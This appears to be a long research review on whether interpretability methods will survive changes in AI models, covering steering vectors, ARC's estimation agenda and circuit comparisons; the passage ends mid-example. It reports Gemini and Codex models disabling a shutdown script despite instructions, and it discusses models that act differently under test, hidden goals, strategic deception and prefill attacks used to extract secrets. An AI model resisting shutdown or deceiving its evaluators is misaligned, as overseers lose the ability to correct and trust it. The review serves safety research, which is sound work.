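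A rerun also has the weaknesses of the original. The vector might partly represent ethical behaviour as well as test awareness, in which case subtracting it would make the model behave worse whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. Researchers can make progress by practising on models whose true behaviour they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with models that the researchers had trained to act differently under evaluation.

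### Training AI systems to do the interpreting

Anthropic's researchers still had to think of the right prompts. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the non-profit lab Transluce, wants to hand more of the work to a trained AI assistant. Steinhardt's proposal has three parts:

1. Choose a task that an AI system can do well only if it has learned something important about another network's internals, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour on and off.
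2. Train an assistant on this task with a very large amount of data.
3. Build the assistant so that people can get at what it has learned.

Steinhardt and colleagues have trained a system that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. One half compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other half answers questions using only that list, so people can inspect everything that passes between them. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can read them, not because they solve superposition. If logical formulas proved easier to read or more expressive, they could replace the list.

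The argument draws partly on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that over decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and eventually lost to general methods that could use more computing power. Steinhardt expects the same to happen in interpretability. A researcher who studies circuits by hand doesn't get much faster when computers do, whereas an AI assistant can improve with more data and training. Transluce adds that the size of AI systems, which overwhelms people, gives such assistants plenty of material to learn from.

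For someone who expects the next model to work differently inside, this is perhaps the most attractive version of the case for methods. The recipe needs activations and a way to score predictions, but nobody has to know in advance what kinds of parts the next model will use. Developers can train a new assistant on that model. But the assistant is a large network too. Steinhardt presumes that it would completely understand the other model in the limit of unlimited data and size, but doesn't establish what a real assistant would miss. A real assistant would see ordinary text far more often than the rare situations that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. People would also understand only as much as they could learn from the assistant, and Steinhardt suggests training assistants directly on how well people do with their help.

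In a companion post, Google DeepMind argues more broadly that interpretability has to use AI progress to automate its own work, and that today's interpretability agents are "the worst they will ever be". It is particularly interested in agents that use existing tools to run investigations, and in models trained to describe activations in words. The same progress that makes models harder to understand should improve both, but it won't improve a finished explanation of GPT-2. The team wants to start now so that interpretability can keep up if AI research accelerates, but its argument is also a reason to put off laborious manual work that an agent may soon do faster.

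### Does a durable method have to ignore the internals?

Some methods don't need activations. In *A Case for Model Agnostic Interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow recommends methods that treat the model as a black box, changing the input and watching how the output changes. You can cover one part of a photograph at a time, for example, and record how much the score for "dog" falls. The same approach works equally well on a neural network, a set of water-filled pipes or a person in a box following instructions. Rumbelow worried that the first dangerous AI might have an architecture on which current interpretability tools fail, and thought adapting those tools was probably non-trivial even for fairly similar networks.

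The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to using "model agnostic" only for black-box methods. Wentworth saw "absolutely no reason" why a method has to be black-box to apply to new architectures, and argued that alignment will need exactly those methods that look inside and still generalize. One reply was that anyone who looks inside must expect to find something specific there, which makes the method less general. Another was that you can describe any AI system as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but hardly anything useful follows from a description that general.

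I'd put the disagreement in terms of how much each method assumes, since there is plenty of room between attention heads and Turing machines.

Steering needs only a layer of activations and a pair of contrasting prompts, so researchers can use it on almost any neural network that reads text. Path patching needs a network that researchers can divide into parts and rerun with some of them frozen, and the general version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues refers only to paths. So Wentworth is right that looking inside a network doesn't tie a method to one architecture. But researchers usually learn less from methods that make fewer assumptions about the network. For example, a vector that suppresses test awareness reveals very little about how the model recognizes a test.

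Black-box methods can be surprisingly good. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The research organization Palisade later reran this simple test on some of OpenAI's Codex models and found that they occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation of Gemini's behaviour did not fully carry over to them.

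Methods that ignore a model's internals may not last either. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model reasons in words, and Google DeepMind thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in vectors. Researchers could still study the activations of those models.

### What proxy tasks might crowd out

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, thought its way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science, because major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and their uses are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years, roughly the team's own horizon. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also responded to the post, comparing interpretability to Venetian glassmaking in a period of upheaval.

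Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. Another commenter agreed, and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. Ngo prefers principled work that would let people know in advance that a solution will hold. That is an advantage if the next model may be very different, because nobody can test a method on it until it exists.

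The post concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though the team disagrees about how much. The team argues that researchers already do more undirected work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably choose more directed work. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whether the insight is real. Researchers can continue after that, but should do so deliberately.

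The work of Lindsey's group is Google DeepMind's best example, but it fits the two-week rule poorly because it owes a lot to curiosity. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on another project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what "the Assistant" is before they found a useful vector. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. The DeepMind team, perhaps rightly, attributes the group's success to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can count on either.

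In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability work can succeed by teaching people how a model thinks or by improving a measured outcome, and that a project can do either without the other. If researchers have to work with internals and still beat black-box methods that skip that slow work, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a measured outcome. Yogesh fears that "we learned something about the model" will stop counting as a separate kind of progress.

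The team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one study it cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Even a single prediction is enough if it is non-trivial and could turn out wrong. The team also asks for thorough comparisons with simpler methods, mainly when a project claims to contribute a method. This is a good answer for an individual project but less reassuring about the field, because the team also wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks, and a deep but incomplete theory might not help with any for years.

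Proxies can also stop tracking the goals they stand for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the team's approach, identifies this as the approach's main risk and says it becomes more likely the harder researchers optimize a proxy. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could mislead, and to replace it when it does.

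A new model could spoil a proxy even if nobody over-optimized it. Prefill attacks, which force a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue, are among the best current ways to extract a model's secrets. Another commenter on the post expected smarter models to become less susceptible to them, so a comparison between prefill attacks and methods that use internals might have a different winner in a few years. The commenter suggested training today's models to know about such attacks and repeating the comparison on them. Someone defending the post accepted this for testing one specific prediction, but preferred using real models wherever they already show the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with test awareness.

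Some expected changes have no good stand-in among today's models yet. Google DeepMind considers models that reason in vectors a high priority, but doesn't know which of today's experimental versions resemble the ones developers will eventually use. It thinks studying any of them would probably teach researchers something, but that doing much useful work on them now is difficult. So the team can't yet say which methods to test in preparation for one of the largest reorganizations it expects.

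## The Alignment Research Center's case: explanations found and used by algorithms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, wants a method that does not depend on guessing how the next model will reason. One algorithm would find an explanation of a neural network, and another would use that explanation to calculate how the network behaves. People would read only the result, such as the probability that the model does something catastrophic. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC accepts that the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

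This gets around Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases. It would also remove the need for people to supply new ideas whenever a model changes, as they must with most methods that produce explanations people can read. The name circuit and the test-awareness vector both depended on such ideas. ARC's algorithms would need more computing power for a new model but, if all went well, no new insight.

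Steinhardt's trained assistants would also take over much of the work, but they generalize from examples, and ARC wants to avoid relying on that.

### A model that waits for 2032

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, illustrates the problem with a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. Developers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect that they were fake. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) suggests randomizing the details that developers can't guess, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the resulting inputs would convince the model. Developers would then need to estimate how often the model misbehaves on these randomized inputs, even if it does so too rarely to see in tests.

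Suppose the model misbehaves only when three neurons are active at once, one for each detail that has to look right. Each is active on one randomized input in 100, and they are independent. The probability of misbehaviour is then

$$p = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

Someone who tests 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of never seeing the misbehaviour. But if they know about the three neurons, they can use the same inputs to measure how often each one is active. Each will be active about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10% and the product of the three frequencies to within roughly 17%. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. In ARC's example, three independent conditions each hold one time in a million. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while the structural estimate would take about 3 million.

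The estimate depends on the explanation being right that the neurons exist and that they activate independently. If they tended to be active together, the true probability could be ten times higher, and 10,000 tests would still probably not reveal the mistake.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that for any network, there is a reasonably short piece of advice about its structure that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation.

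If you average a network's output over $N$ random inputs, your expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. Write $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that you choose. Sampling then has an error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance and costs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The matching sampling principle demands the same performance from an estimator that doesn't rely on sampling:

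For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that, for every setting $\theta$ of the network's parameters, there is an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator is mechanistic, runs in time $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

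- $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the output of the network with parameters $\theta$, a single number. In the safety application, $M_\theta$ includes a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of catastrophe.
- $x$ and $c$ are two random strings of bits that together form the input. The estimator averages over $x$ while $c$, the context, stays fixed.
- $\mathbb{E}_x$ and $\mathbb{E}_c$ are averages over all values of $x$ and $c$, and $\mathrm{Var}_x$ is the variance as $x$ changes.
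- $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$ is the estimate.
- $|\theta|$ is the length of the parameters, $\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)$ is the time for one run of the network, and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of".

The random context prevents $\pi$ from just storing the network's average output for the estimator to return. Different contexts give far too many averages for $\pi$ to list, so $\pi$ has to contain something more like an understanding of the network.

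ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, unless $\pi$ contains a reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. This makes sense for a network that may behave well only on the inputs people try, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

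ARC expects that there will always be a good enough explanation because it believes that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a circuit might output 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation $\pi$ can describe. Another is that only ten input bits matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The shortfall is then luck, but $\pi$ can still specify that only ten bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

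ARC hopes only to match sampling in general, because some networks have little structure to exploit. It expects trained networks to have a great deal of structure, so that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case would do far better on them.

The subscript in $\mathbb{G}_M$ means that the estimator can depend on the architecture. A new model with the same architecture would need only a new $\pi$, which an algorithm is supposed to find. A new architecture might also need a new estimator, and so far ARC's researchers have had to invent those. If a special case of the conjecture is true, a single estimator would work for all Turing machines with a limit on their running time, but nobody has such an estimator. The earlier objection to Turing machines was that hardly anything useful follows from such a general description, but here $\pi$ would supply the details.

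### Explaining a model while it trains

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of its conjecture. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that follows the training run and builds up $\pi$ in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, developers' costs would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

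The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes how this could produce an aligned model:

1. Monitor training and detect new structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator to calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour on the relevant inputs.
4. Train the model to make that probability smaller.

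Developers could then train against a failure that had never occurred in any test. Winer also lists an optional fifth ingredient, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag good-looking outputs that the model produced for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly set this aside, and Winer admits being unable to even begin explaining how it would work.

ARC's reason for watching the training run comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled using a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same output for the same input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer argues that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who had watched the structure form might still be able to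 describe it. The method may therefore not work for an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

ARC doesn't yet know what the advice should look like. Winer's best guess is some form of compression. For example, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine the game-playing network AlphaZero. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. As of June 2026, ARC planned to follow a model through training but had results only on simpler problems.

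### What ARC has shown so far

ARC's first experiments on rare outputs used language models with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. Hilton and Gabriel Wu chose a word such as "tree" and tried to estimate how often a model would rank it as the most likely next word on random text. They ran each model about a billion times to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

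Their best method based on internals split each final activation into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, this effectively turns $n$ samples into $n^2$. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs more likely to produce the word and then corrects for that bias. Hilton classes importance sampling as black-box, although it uses the model's gradients, and hopes future methods will make much more use of the layers before the last.

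ARC then turned to simpler networks and got much better results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers without attention. The weights were random, as they are before training. The task was to estimate a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

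Their algorithm, cumulant propagation, keeps a list of *cumulants* (statistics that summarize a distribution) and never runs the network. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve.

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, use the weights to update them.
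3. At each activation function (the simple non-linear step between matrices), replace the function with an approximating polynomial and update the cumulants again.
4. After the last layer, report the mean.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a more accurate answer. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, compared with $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fairly small $\varepsilon$. In experiments at width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the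 number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their relative error was under 30%. That many samples would have had about a 1% chance of including even one such event.

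This is an impressive result, but it tests only half of the proposal. A random network has no learned structure, so the advice $\pi$ is empty and the result doesn't test whether $\pi$ can be found for a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would update the advice after each small change that training makes to the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of what matters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the advice would have to identify them.

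Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees apply only to random networks. In late 2025 ARC also reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes. One entrant, skye_nygaard, reported in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) an adjusted error 4.2 times lower than the reference for random sampling, on 50 networks. The entry used the same set of inputs for every network, so it beat random sampling by choosing better test inputs, without explaining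 anything about the network. A good score in the contest therefore isn't necessarily progress towards ARC's larger goal.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. ARC takes his criticism seriously. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

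Matolcsi mainly worries that the explaining algorithm will have no way to select what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better, so an algorithm rewarded for finding it might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Finding the explanation could then take arbitrarily more compute than training the model, and the algorithm might run out of time before it reached anything dangerous.

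The alternative is to let the algorithm accept some facts without explanation. This is sometimes necessary, because nothing inside a model explains why "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training text. But "the model behaves well whenever people test it" is also a regularity, and accepting it without explanation would defeat the purpose of looking for explanations.

A second difficulty came up in the discussion of Matolcsi's posts. A model that is only pretending to be aligned can perform as well in training as an honest one, so there is no obvious reason why an algorithm that searches for explanations of good performance would find one that includes the pretence. Ordinary training only has to find some model that performs well, whereas the explanation has to cover scheming reliably without also covering countless other details that don't affect performance.

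Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that the plan had changed since Matolcsi left. ARC now wants a single $\pi$, about as large as the model, to describe all the structure the model has learned, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. The estimator can work out unstructured details when a question requires them. Only facts about the outside world, which reach the model through its data, may go unexplained. For example, ARC once expected to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but now wants to derive from the network itself how much less often a chess-playing model wins after losing its queen.

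Christiano wants the facts that come from data to be the simplest set from which the model's behaviour follows. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. But "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an algorithm that prefers simple facts would not adopt it as a starting point.

This answers the second difficulty better than the first. If $\pi$ describes everything that training put into the weights, it will include any hidden strategy, even one that never affected performance. But a complete description is presumably harder to find than a selective one. Christiano concedes that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC has no worked example of those steps on a trained network. Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

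### Christiano's odds

Christiano describes ARC's work as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising results, and he thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. The second bet, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, a similar search can find an explanation for it.

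He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Matolcsi says people at ARC usually put the chance at 10–20%, but his own estimate would be much lower. Matolcsi thinks ARC is more likely to produce some useful technique along the way, as mechanistic interpretability produced SAEs.

Christiano still considers this the most promising single backup plan. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview, also reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

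His argument doesn't depend on future models working very differently from today's. He suspects that AI will change less between now and when it becomes broadly superhuman than it did over the past ten years. He worries that models may learn to avoid getting caught, and that people may become unable to recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. A method that relies on people judging a model's behaviour could then fail even on a model that works much like its predecessor.

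He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the bet is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Winer suggests that finding good toy examples of learned structure in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

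## Whether circuits and features carry over to other models

There is now a fair amount of data on how much of what researchers learn about one model holds in the next, which both sides of the argument so far have had to guess. Researchers have looked for the same circuit in larger models, in other model families and at different points in training, and they have compared what whole networks represent. Some studies report remarkable consistency and others almost none, largely because researchers define "the same" differently.

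### What counts as a match

Sean Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary paper. The imaginary paper reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a tiny model, Pythia-14m, are "noun phrase heads", which connect adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from a different random starting point, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The claim can carry over only in some broader form, which the imaginary paper doesn't specify.

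The narrow and broad claims about GPT-2 small's name circuit would each need a different kind of match:

| Level | Claim about GPT-2 small | What would match it in another model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name | Corresponding heads, with corresponding connections |
| Algorithm | Some heads mark the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name | The same steps in the same order, in whichever heads |
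| Function | Some set of heads makes the model choose the name that occurs once | Any set of heads whose removal destroys that ability |

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing circuits:

- *Functional*: disabling each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
- *Developmental*: the circuits appear at similar points in training.
- *Positional*: they sit at similar depths, counted either in layers or as a fraction of the whole network.
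- *Relational*: they have a similar internal structure and similar connections to the rest of the model.
- *Configurational*: their weights are similar in some deeper sense, such as their position in the space of possible weights.

Two circuits can match on some axes and not on others. Induction heads match well across models on the first four axes, but Trott knows of nobody who has checked the fifth.

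Trott tried the scheme on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The experiment used Pythia, a suite of open language models trained on the same data, with many snapshots saved during training. Trott took four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points each, and measured how strongly every head attended to the previous token. Models of the same size developed 1-back heads at almost the same time. Development was also quite similar across sizes, although the larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and their best heads were more specialized.

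This is encouraging, but 1-back heads are about the simplest mechanism a language model can have. Trott also measured only where the heads attended and did not disable them. The study therefore shows that the heads develop similarly across models, but it is still a reasonable guess, not a finding, that they function similarly.

### The same algorithm in different heads

The most cited evidence that circuits carry over is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were choosing the right name, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each training snapshot, an automated method scored every connection in the model,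 and the team kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The attention heads involved changed considerably during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main "successor head", which continues sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

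To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the name circuit at the end of training. It had the same main steps as GPT-2's: detecting the repeated name, directing the name movers away from it, and writing the answer. In the last step, copy suppression heads work alongside the name movers by lowering the scores of words that have already appeared.

For each step, they used path patching to measure the effect of disabling the heads in question, as a share of the effect of disabling every head that could have influenced the same point. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. After the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable even while individual heads changed function. They were also high in the larger models.

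Even here, whether the circuit carries over depends on how closely you compare the models. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones do. Both GPT-2 and Pythia have copy suppression heads, but in GPT-2 they lower the score of the correct name and make the model worse at the task, while in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong name and help. The finding that these heads suppress names already in the text therefore carries over from GPT-2 to Pythia, but their effect on performance does not.

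The scores also allow for a lot of variation. If a step scores 50%, heads outside the account supply half of the influence on it. Tigges and colleagues searched for types of head already described in other models, so they were more likely to notice a familiar mechanism than an unfamiliar one beside it. All their models also share an architecture, a training recipe and a dataset. The result is good evidence that, within one model family and on tasks that small models can do, an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change.

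### How much do two circuits differ within one model?

Suppose someone compares the circuits for a task in two versions of a model and finds that they share only 40% of their connections. To tell whether the model reorganized between versions, you also need to know how much two circuits for that task overlap when they come from the same version.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task was copying: the model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. They made three separate draws for each of these five conditions and extracted a circuit for each draw in each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

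Circuits were compared using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from two samples of the same kind of words scored only 0.385, and circuits from different kinds of words scored 0.366. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763.

Nearly all of this variation turned out to be irrelevant to what the circuits do:

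- Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- The connections shared by most conditions preserved at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.
- The textbook mechanism for copying, in which previous token heads feed induction heads, was 85% to 100% common to all five conditions.

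Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and found that the circuits then differed in function as well as structure.

We would learn very little from a 40% overlap between two models' connections, because two circuits from a single model may overlap no more than that. The comparison also has to include function, for example by testing whether each circuit still works on the other's inputs.

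Comparing circuits by their heads instead of their connections makes them look more accurate than they are. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections their method had picked, the circuits' apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. Tigges and colleagues, like most researchers, worked at the level of heads, which is less strict.

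### Circuits that match because everything uses them

Circuits can also look alike for a bad reason. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of a model's parts that mattered most, and they defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

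They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLPs. The results were almost opposite:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

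Circuits made of coarse parts seem stable within each task, but they are roughly the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but hardly any neuron recurs from one example to the next. A second scoring method gave the same contrast, although the specificity gap for coarse parts was larger, at 5.4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features behaved much like those made of neurons.

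This weakens one of the better-known results about reuse. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reported that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. Li and Subramani point out that work like this treats shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, but every task might need those components. The same problem applies to comparisons between models. When a new model uses certain early MLP blocks for addition, as the old one did, the match is only interesting if disabling those blocks hurts addition more than it hurts everything else.

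Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, another open model, through its training. The overlap between the components used for different examples of a task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, then declined. Tigges and colleagues found that a task's overall circuit grew more similar to its final form during training. The two findings are compatible, because a circuit can stabilize on average while individual examples use it in more varied ways. But the decline in overlap suggests that further training can make a single circuit diagram a worse description of what happens on any given input.

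### Comparing whole representations

All these studies have to decide which parts to compare. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids the decision by comparing everything a layer represents. Run the same $n$ inputs through two networks. Put the first network's activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per input, and the second's in a matrix $Y$. Subtract each column's average, so that only differences between inputs remain. Then

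$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ are the two networks' kernels, which are tables of similarities between inputs. Huh and colleagues use such kernels in their argument for convergence. CKA measures how closely the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can compare networks whose activation vectors have different lengths.

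*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) applied this to 16 language models from eight families: a core group of 14 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two with 70 and 72 billion. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Usama and Chang recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. In each model, they looked for the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and used that layer to divide the network into "pre-decision" and "post-decision" layers.

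CKA averaged 0.875 across all 91 pairs in the core group before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but solve it differently. They expect that findings about how models process input will carry over between architectures, but that findings about reasoning circuits in late layers mostly won't. If they're right, findings about these reasoning circuits, which matter most for safety, are the least likely to last.

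Their control experiment weakens the optimistic half of this conclusion. They also ran the comparison on untrained networks with random weights, which scored 0.864, while the trained networks scored 0.612. An untrained network has no induction heads and no stored facts, so a score of 0.875 cannot by itself show that two models process their input with the same circuits.

Usama and Chang infer that most of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less alike. The control doesn't fully support this inference. Untrained networks could be similar in superficial ways, such as how they encode a prompt's length or which of the four benchmarks it came from, while trained networks could be less similar overall but similar in more important ways.

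For example, suppose each network represents only prompt length and the answer, in separate directions, and the two are uncorrelated.

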